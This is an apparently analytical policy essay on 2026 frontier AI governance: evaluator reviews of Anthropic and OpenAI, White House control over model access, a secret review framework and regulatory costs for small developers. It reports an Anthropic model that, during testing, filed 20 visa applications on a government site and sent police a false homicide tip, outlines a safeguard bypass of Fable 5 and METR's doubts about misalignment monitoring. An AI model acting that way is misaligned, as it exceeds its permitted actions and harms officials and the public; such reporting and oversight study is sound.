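|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly as much as the company's own risk team | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | No |
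| Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Models, records and staff relevant to an agreed topic | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Public models, and whatever else developers agree to share | The institute publishes its own reports, but confidentiality may limit them | No |
| CAISI | The US government | The same | The US government | Not by its own authority |

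### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, made claims that were hard for evaluators to assess. It argued, among other things, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe and widespread misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend, was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment the company thought more plausible.

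METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that part of the argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated METR's employee-like access, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

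Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. Reassurance based on limited abilities would weaken with each stronger model. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

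The reviewers also saw the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression, even if every sentence in it was true.

The reviewers had only Anthropic's report, so they could not check it against the company's systems. If Anthropic had overlooked a failure, the report would not have included it. The reviewers could find gaps in the reasoning and say how much the evidence supported, but they could not establish that the models were well aligned or that the monitors worked.

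Anthropic had the right to block an unflattering review by METR but let METR publish it, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But the review supported the company's main conclusion. A harder test would be METR deciding that a model was too dangerous to use when Anthropic disagreed.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself and had updated one of them since its previous report, and METR's disagreement did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

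### Conclusions without the evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions about AI-driven research at Anthropic, but not most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

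According to Bot Mutiny, METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent. The estimate is relevant to developers' power as well as to safety, because it comes from outside the company and covers how much the company gains from using its own models. Without the redacted evidence, other researchers cannot judge whether twice is a better estimate than 1.3 times.

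A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra explains that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends on difficult scientific judgements. Outsiders need to see the evidence to check those judgements and to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

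Cotra adds that companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from what they publish, so secrecy slows the development of common standards. This argument conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Keeping a faster training method secret may well be good for safety, since it avoids speeding up competitors, but it also protects the company's lead. Only someone who sees the redacted passage, such as an evaluator, can judge which motive fits it better.

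### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and lacks real independence, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules accountants follow would probably force METR to step aside.

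Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems financially independent, since it took no payment, and its published reviews don't read like favours. Its operational independence is harder to defend. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments and acknowledges that they have supplied access and free use of models. If those companies stopped cooperating, METR could still test public models, but it would lose the access that made its recent reports valuable.

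According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Such work may produce safer models, but it isn't the same as examining the company on the public's behalf.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests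 before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the investigation found. A company has good reason to enforce its confidentiality rules, and permission to talk to an evaluator doesn't cover sharing every document. But whichever account is true, employees who saw this happen may now be more guarded with evaluators. California's SB 53 would reassure them only a little, because it protects reports to certain authorities and to responsible people inside the company but doesn't mention private evaluators.

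Under the terms of the November programme, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over whether employees' testimony is published. That testimony may be most useful when the company would rather not confirm it. Apollo is still allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and to explain how that limited its conclusions.

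Government institutes don't depend on developers for their budgets, but they answer to politicians. The US government has reportedly instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. There are reasons to keep some of this work confidential, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers, and companies may share more if they expect it to stay private. But these are better reasons to redact reports than to stop publishing them. CAISI's earlier reports showed the public how far DeepSeek and Kimi models trailed American ones, a central question in the dispute over restricting them. If CAISI reports only to officials, they will learn more about developers, but the public will know less about both. The White House has also kept the framework for its own model reviews secret.

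### Who can act on a finding?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR's staff work for a non-profit that can at most publish its findings or leave and explain why.

The British institute has the same problem despite being part of a government. It found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards before the public did, and the company still made the decision to release.

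The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Together, an evaluator and such a committee could restrain the company's managers, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure and the public cannot make it act.

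Regulators could also use evaluators' findings to enforce the law. If a developer broke its own safety framework, California's Attorney General might first learn of it from a published finding. The European Commission could follow up a warning from METR with a formal inspection. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, although developers will hire the auditors. Redactions matter more to regulators than to general readers, because officials can't follow up a problem that the published version leaves out.

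Publicity alone sometimes gets a developer to change its behavior, as it did when Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden limits visible. It works best when the developer has little to lose by giving way. Anthropic lost little from that change, but giving up an internal model that speeds up its research would set it back a great deal.

### Safety, but not access

None of these evaluators has a published assignment to examine whom a developer serves. METR studies misalignment, monitoring and automated research. OpenAI's assessors study training, safeguards and internal tests, and the government institutes mostly study what models can do and how well their safeguards hold.

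An evaluator could therefore approve everything about Mythos 5 without ever asking why one hospital got it and another did not. Testing a model also doesn't explain why a developer cuts off a customer, so even the best possible test of Claude would not have shown why Windsurf lost its supply.

Safety findings can justify keeping a model restricted if its safeguards are weak, or remove the excuse for restricting it if they are strong. But they don't help a developer choose which of two qualified applicants to admit.

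Access decisions might be easier to examine than alignment. An embedded evaluator could compare a sample of approvals and refusals with the developer's stated criteria, and check whether competitors or critics fared worse than similar applicants. This would require no new science, only the applications, the reasons for each decision, and permission to examine them. METR's access at Anthropic may already cover much of this. As far as the published terms show, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked an evaluator to do this work.

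## What happened when the White House began choosing who gets access?

Until the summer of 2026, American developers chose their own users. Then, within about two months, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models, asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and began helping to select the organisations that get new models early. Shevlane had suggested in 2022 that public authorities could take back some of a developer's power over access, and these actions are the fullest trial of that idea so far. The government has taken some of that power but has published very few of the rules it uses.

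### From Mythos to a voluntary review

Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington because hackers could use a model like it to attack important computer networks. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China.

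The White House was already considering a stronger measure. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not be able to block it. The draft that reached President Trump went further and required a 90-day review. The Next Web reported that Trump rejected the draft on 21 May and called off the planned signing because of worries that it would weaken the American lead in AI.

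Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, sets out a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. After that, "trusted partners" selected jointly by the developer and the government get the model before everyone else.

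In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer could comply fully and still keep the public waiting for months.

Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't specify who qualifies, how to apply, or who makes the final decision if the developer and the government disagree. One clause bars reading the section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another prevents anyone from using the order to claim a right against the government in court.

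A separate part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include covered frontier models where appropriate. But the duty falls on the department, and no developer has to supply anyone, so the clause doesn't guarantee access for a power company that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing in April.

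### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used compulsion before the voluntary process existed. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Amazon was a Glasswing partner but also develops its own models.

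Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

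An order about foreigners therefore cut off Americans too, because a developer can only enforce distinctions it can check. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed nationality-based controls. If they adopt them, a future order could be narrower, but users would have to give up more personal information to get any access.

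Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. As Anthropic understood it, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were sound, the government took a model off the market for something people could already do with competing models.

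Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also said that CAISI, the government's testing body, had examined Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials still had some reason for doubt, because British government researchers had come close to completely defeating the safeguards within days. But by Anthropic's account, officials had offered only verbal evidence of a problem when they issued the order.

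The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, but that this order met none of those conditions. It also warned that if one narrow way around the safeguards justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a model, because nobody knows how to make one that resists every such attempt.

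Because Anthropic hosted the models, the government was able to take them offline worldwide with one letter. Shevlane had relied on governments having this kind of power over developers, but he had proposed standards for developers to follow. Anthropic instead received an order that didn't explain what the company had done wrong.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which says "A license is no longer required" to export either model. An export licence is legally different from a licence to release a model, but requiring one had the same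 effect on a service that had users worldwide and could not check their nationality.

The government lifted the restrictions in return for commitments from Anthropic, according to DW, which cited a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters. In its announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses, and computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter blocked harmless coding requests more often as well, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary customers too.

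The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious such a weakness is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of its four criteria is how much a technique adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Amazon's discovery would score very low on that criterion, according to Anthropic's tests. A scale like this might have led to a milder response in June, but this is uncertain because officials gave no indication in the letter of how they had reached their decision.

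Insurance Journal (2026) called the order the most significant official intrusion into an AI company's operations so far and said it could set a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile and argued that its reversals undermined global AI safety and governance. De Mooy points out that businesses that relied on Fable 5 learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier, with no published criteria and no defined way to restore access.

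### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI was affected next. It had planned an open launch for its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Bad news" and explained that the government had asked for the limit.

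Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the group. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI's announcement referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not necessarily mean that the government approved them. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, so keeping a customer that officials objected to would have been risky.

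OpenAI said that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" and expected broader access within weeks. The administration approved the broader access on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay was short, but De Mooy notes that no rule set when the review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ran out.

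The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing supports this argument but doesn't prove why OpenAI agreed. OpenAI already restricted some cyber abilities to vetted users through its own programme, now called Daybreak, so it may have shared part of the government's concern, but Altman's reaction suggests OpenAI would not have chosen these limits itself.

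Trump's supporters in the technology industry disagreed about the new policy. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that the president had promised to win the AI race by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", he wrote, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But Sacks also blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for coming to Washington in April and describing Mythos as, in effect, a cyberweapon. When a developer publicises a danger to justify its own restrictions, it also gives the government a reason to impose others.

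Foreign organisations stood to lose more access than American ones. Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries in early June, but the government's approval of 26 June covered only organisations in the United States. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from allied countries. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by then, so this mainly affected restricted models such as Mythos 5.

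### Gold Eagle and the dispute over who approves partners

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies find and fix software flaws. Executive Order 14409 had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and help distribute fixes. That part of the order does not give the clearinghouse a role in deciding who can use a model.

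CNBC reported on 17 July, in an article republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. It cited two people familiar with the matter. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the participants in future launches to selected partners. A source also told CNBC that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. This put in doubt whether Glasswing and Daybreak would remain company-led programmes.

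A White House official told CNBC the opposite, saying that the government does not approve releases, that companies choose whether to take part in any testing or meetings, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

Other outlets soon repeated the story. The Next Web's headline, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, stated as fact what CNBC had attributed to unnamed sources, and Quartz (2026) summarised CNBC's report. Neither outlet independently confirmed the story, so the most specific claims come from only one or two people.

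The official's denial doesn't fit very well with the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which behaved as if it alone decided the timing and scope of its releases. Anthropic wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 "following the US government's approval". It legally needed that approval while the export controls were in force. But Anthropic announced in the same post that the controls had ended, and said it was still coordinating with the government to readmit other American and foreign Glasswing partners. OpenAI had also limited its launch at the government's request.

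The official may have been describing the law, while CNBC's sources were describing what happened in practice. The order gives the government no power to veto a partner, but the government had used another power to shut down a model five weeks earlier. A developer that had experienced or watched that shutdown would probably treat an official's objection to a partner as final. It is less certain that Gold Eagle itself began approving partners, because that would go well beyond the role the order gives it.

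### The secret framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process in detail. They finished on time, by 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the final version with a larger group of companies at staff-level meetings. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those that would know the details.

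Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed at those meetings and spoke to Axios' *Scoop*. They said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", so a developer with a borderline model could not be sure whether the framework covered it.

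Models under review would have to stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Axios did not specify whether these were government employees or the developer's own. If they were the developer's, the rule would be a rare official limit on how a company uses its own unreleased model. The limit would be brief, though, because officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. By then, a company may have been using the model internally for months.

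The framework does not cover open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. The exemption makes some sense, because the government cannot control who uses a model after its developer has published the weights. But a review before publication would be the only chance to stop a dangerous open release, and the framework does not provide for one.

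Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched Fable 5 in general ability. Under the framework as Axios described it, Ergo would not have needed even a voluntary review, although the government had taken Fable 5 offline in June because of a report by Amazon's researchers. Ergo may be less dangerous than Fable 5 would be without its safeguards, but the framework would exempt it either way.

### About a hundred trusted partners

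According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had approved access by early August. De Mooy considers this list the least examined part of the process and potentially the most consequential. The government had published no criteria for joining it. Anthropic's own list, for Glasswing, had about 200 members in June, so the approved list was probably shorter, though it is unclear how much the two overlapped.

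A place on the list was valuable because a partner could use a new model before others had it, either to repair its systems or to get ahead of its competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Companies wanted to join but had no published account of how. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was also uncertain whether any foreign government could qualify.

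Anthropic had given reasons for its choice of Glasswing partners, but the only publicly known reasons for the government's list are the two broad aims in the executive order.

### Attempts to get the framework published

The executive order classifies the tests that determine whether a model is covered, and it does not require officials to publish the framework. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the government revealed exactly how it tests hacking ability, a developer could train a model to do badly on those tests, and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry American officials most.

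That reasoning does not extend to the whole framework. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but points out that the government has for decades published the thresholds in its export-control rules, such as the strength of an encryption system, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Publishing the conditions for becoming a trusted partner would not teach anyone how to attack a computer either. The best reason to hide partners' names is that hackers might target them, and Anthropic also withheld many of its partners' names. But that risk does not seem to justify hiding the criteria for choosing them.

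Smaller AI companies complained that they could not see the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Several senators wrote to the administration for information. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by early September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

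Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued to get it. In September the government released 132 pages of records, with almost everything of interest blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the records showed little more than the involvement of two officials: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer on the case, called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more records.

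*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the administration had still not released the framework. It was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The framework apparently remained secret in early December.

### The turn to self-regulation

In the autumn the administration put more emphasis on letting companies govern themselves. At the end of September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). To carry it out, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let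 industry leaders form their own organisation to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

Within days the force was making demands. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website during testing, 19 of them in August. Officials had not processed any of the applications, and the model had not broken into the department's systems. An Anthropic model, possibly the same one, had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

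The Super Intelligence Force responded that every AI company must report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this process "is not optional", as first reported by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A week later, as it began work under a 120-day deadline, the force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

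VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, found this a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after the president had endorsed a voluntary system. The two positions are partly compatible, because companies could write their own rules on testing and oversight and still have to tell the government when a model harms someone else. Many professions that set their own standards also have to report accidents.

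The legal basis is less clear. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. In mid-November, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) still described an incident-reporting regime as something Congress could create. State law would not have filled the gap, because California's definition of a critical incident is probably too narrow to include unprocessed visa applications.

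The demand therefore resembled the government's dealings with OpenAI in June. In both cases, officials told companies what to do without citing a law that required it, and the companies had to guess what would happen if they refused. Companies may also have an incentive to comply. The software company Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the force has urged agencies to limit the liability of firms that report serious incidents.

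It is unclear whether self-regulation replaced the secret framework. Conner was still writing about a de facto licensing system two weeks after the companies signed the accord, and the government has not publicly explained what happened to the trusted-partner list. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both taking applications for their restricted models, but the White House was still involved in choosing some of Anthropic's partners. Outsiders could not tell whether an organisation that met a company's requirements also needed the government's consent.

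### Who decides now?

The table applies the four questions about accountability to Glasswing as Anthropic first ran it and to the government's scheme.

| Question | Glasswing, April 2026 | Trusted-partner scheme, from summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Anthropic | The developer and the government together, under the executive order. CNBC's sources say that the government must approve each partner. |
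| By what criteria? | Broad reasons that Anthropic published, with no threshold for joining | Two broad aims in the executive order, with no published criteria |
| Who can see the decision? | Anthropic named its launch partners but not most of the others | The government and the developers involved |
| Who can overturn a refusal? | Nobody outside Anthropic | No known appeal, and the executive order creates no enforceable right |

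Only the first answer clearly changed. The criteria became more obscure, and a refused applicant still had no way to appeal. By Bovens's definition, the developers became more accountable in one respect, because officials could question them and impose consequences. But the officials themselves answered to no comparable forum. As far as the public knows, Congress received no regular account of their decisions, and the lawsuit had so far produced mostly blank pages.

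The developers lost control over the timing of their most important launches. Anthropic had two models offline for 19 days, and OpenAI had to postpone a general release for about two weeks. They also could no longer choose their first customers on their own. Both losses are hard to measure, because a company may now drop a partner or delay a launch before any official asks.

Developers kept nearly all their other powers. They still hold the weights, set prices and rules of use, keep records of what customers do, and can cut off a customer for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. They also still control their internal models. The government's review is tied to a planned release, so a company has no obvious reason to submit a model it never intends to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A burdensome review could encourage companies to keep more of their best models to themselves.

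Applicants gained very little from the change. In April an organisation that wanted Mythos Preview had to persuade one company, but under the new arrangement it may also have to persuade the government, and either can turn it down. Officials could urge a developer to admit certain applicants, such as a group of rural hospitals, and the executive order encourages something of the kind. But a hospital cannot require officials to help, and if it never gets the model, it may not find out whether the developer or the government refused.

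## Does regulation favour the largest developers?

An organisation that one developer refuses can sometimes go to another. If rules meant to restrain developers drove the smaller ones out of the market, that organisation would have fewer alternatives, and the remaining developers would have more power over it. Critics of AI regulation say this could happen because compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's income, or because large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves.

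### The weight of a fixed cost

Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork. Legislators could apply it to everyone or exempt companies that earn less than $500 million, roughly as the state frontier AI laws do for most of their duties.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue with no exemption | Share with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0% |
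| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the burden on the $500 million company is 100 times heavier, relative to revenue, than the burden on the $50 billion one. The exemption spares the smallest company the cost, but it creates a sudden increase at $500 million in revenue. A company that grew from $499 million to $500 million would take on $10 million in costs for $1 million in extra revenue. If it kept 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it would need about $50 million in extra sales to cover the cost. It might delay a deal that would take it just over the threshold, or sell itself to a larger competitor that already bears the cost. The increase matters less to a company whose revenue doubles every year, because it would add that $50 million in about seven weeks.

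A $10 million cost is also small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. It would add 5% to a $200 million training budget. The need for chips and capital probably keeps far more companies from developing frontier models than paperwork does.

Delay could hurt a small developer more than the cost of complying would. A start-up with one product and enough cash for a year would use up a quarter of that cash during a 90-day review, while a large company could keep selling its older models.

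According to Lawfare, start-ups say the $500 million exemptions do not spare them higher compliance costs, and they may be right. A bank that buys from a large developer and an exempt one may ask both for the same audit report. A start-up that builds its product on a regulated company's model may also pay some of that company's compliance costs through higher prices.

### What happened after the GDPR

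The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives some idea of how large these effects can be. Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many of those vendors handle personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which vendors more than 27,000 of the world's top websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018.

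In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU users. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* named Google and Facebook as the winners.

Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, according to the published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators had scrutinised most. It is hard to explain such a sharp initial change in a single week by anything except the law. The reason for the later recovery is less clear. Websites may have grown less afraid of enforcement or found that they needed the vendors.

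Small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, which is a different mechanism from the one in the fixed-cost argument. A website that fears getting into trouble for how its vendors handle data may feel safer with a well-known vendor. Companies that buy AI could behave the same way if the law held them responsible for their suppliers.

In other respects the study applies poorly to frontier AI. Websites had many small vendors they could drop, whereas a handful of companies already make the most capable models. Any loss would fall mostly on developers just behind the frontier and on companies that might have entered the market later, and a study of existing vendors would miss those potential entrants. The GDPR also applied to small vendors, while the state laws put most of their duties on large developers.

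Recovery might take longer in AI, though. A website can restore a vendor by adding a few lines of code. A developer that cancels a large training run because of a new rule may lose its researchers and its place in the queue for chips, and may never catch up.

### Regulating only the large companies

Legislators could avoid much of this by writing rules only for large developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Dean Ball is the former White House adviser who later criticised the hidden limits on Fable 5.

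Under a law of this kind, a small company could train many models without taking on the duties, while a large one would have to account for its whole operation, which could include models it never releases. This approach suits dangers that outside evaluators have found hard to assess by testing a finished product.

Thresholds based on computing power once gave small companies similar protection. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could focus on the few companies scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and so keep the burden on those best able to bear it. Caputo warned that this approach would weaken if developers began to improve models in other ways.

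In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed combining the two tests. Federal rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The paper also proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue, which would at least make the penalties proportionate to size.

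David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations is far too low. Leading models use about 10²⁷, roughly 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October Sacks wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

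If the bill kept the financial tests from June, an ordinary start-up would be exempt however much computing it used. But the rules could eventually cover some start-ups too. More companies will pass a fixed $500 million threshold as AI sales grow, and the spending test could cover a start-up that has raised billions and sold nothing. The Decoder reported that Anthropic suggested reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and later replacing computing power with a measure of what a model can do. Dangerous abilities will probably need less and less computing, so that change could extend the rules to smaller developers.

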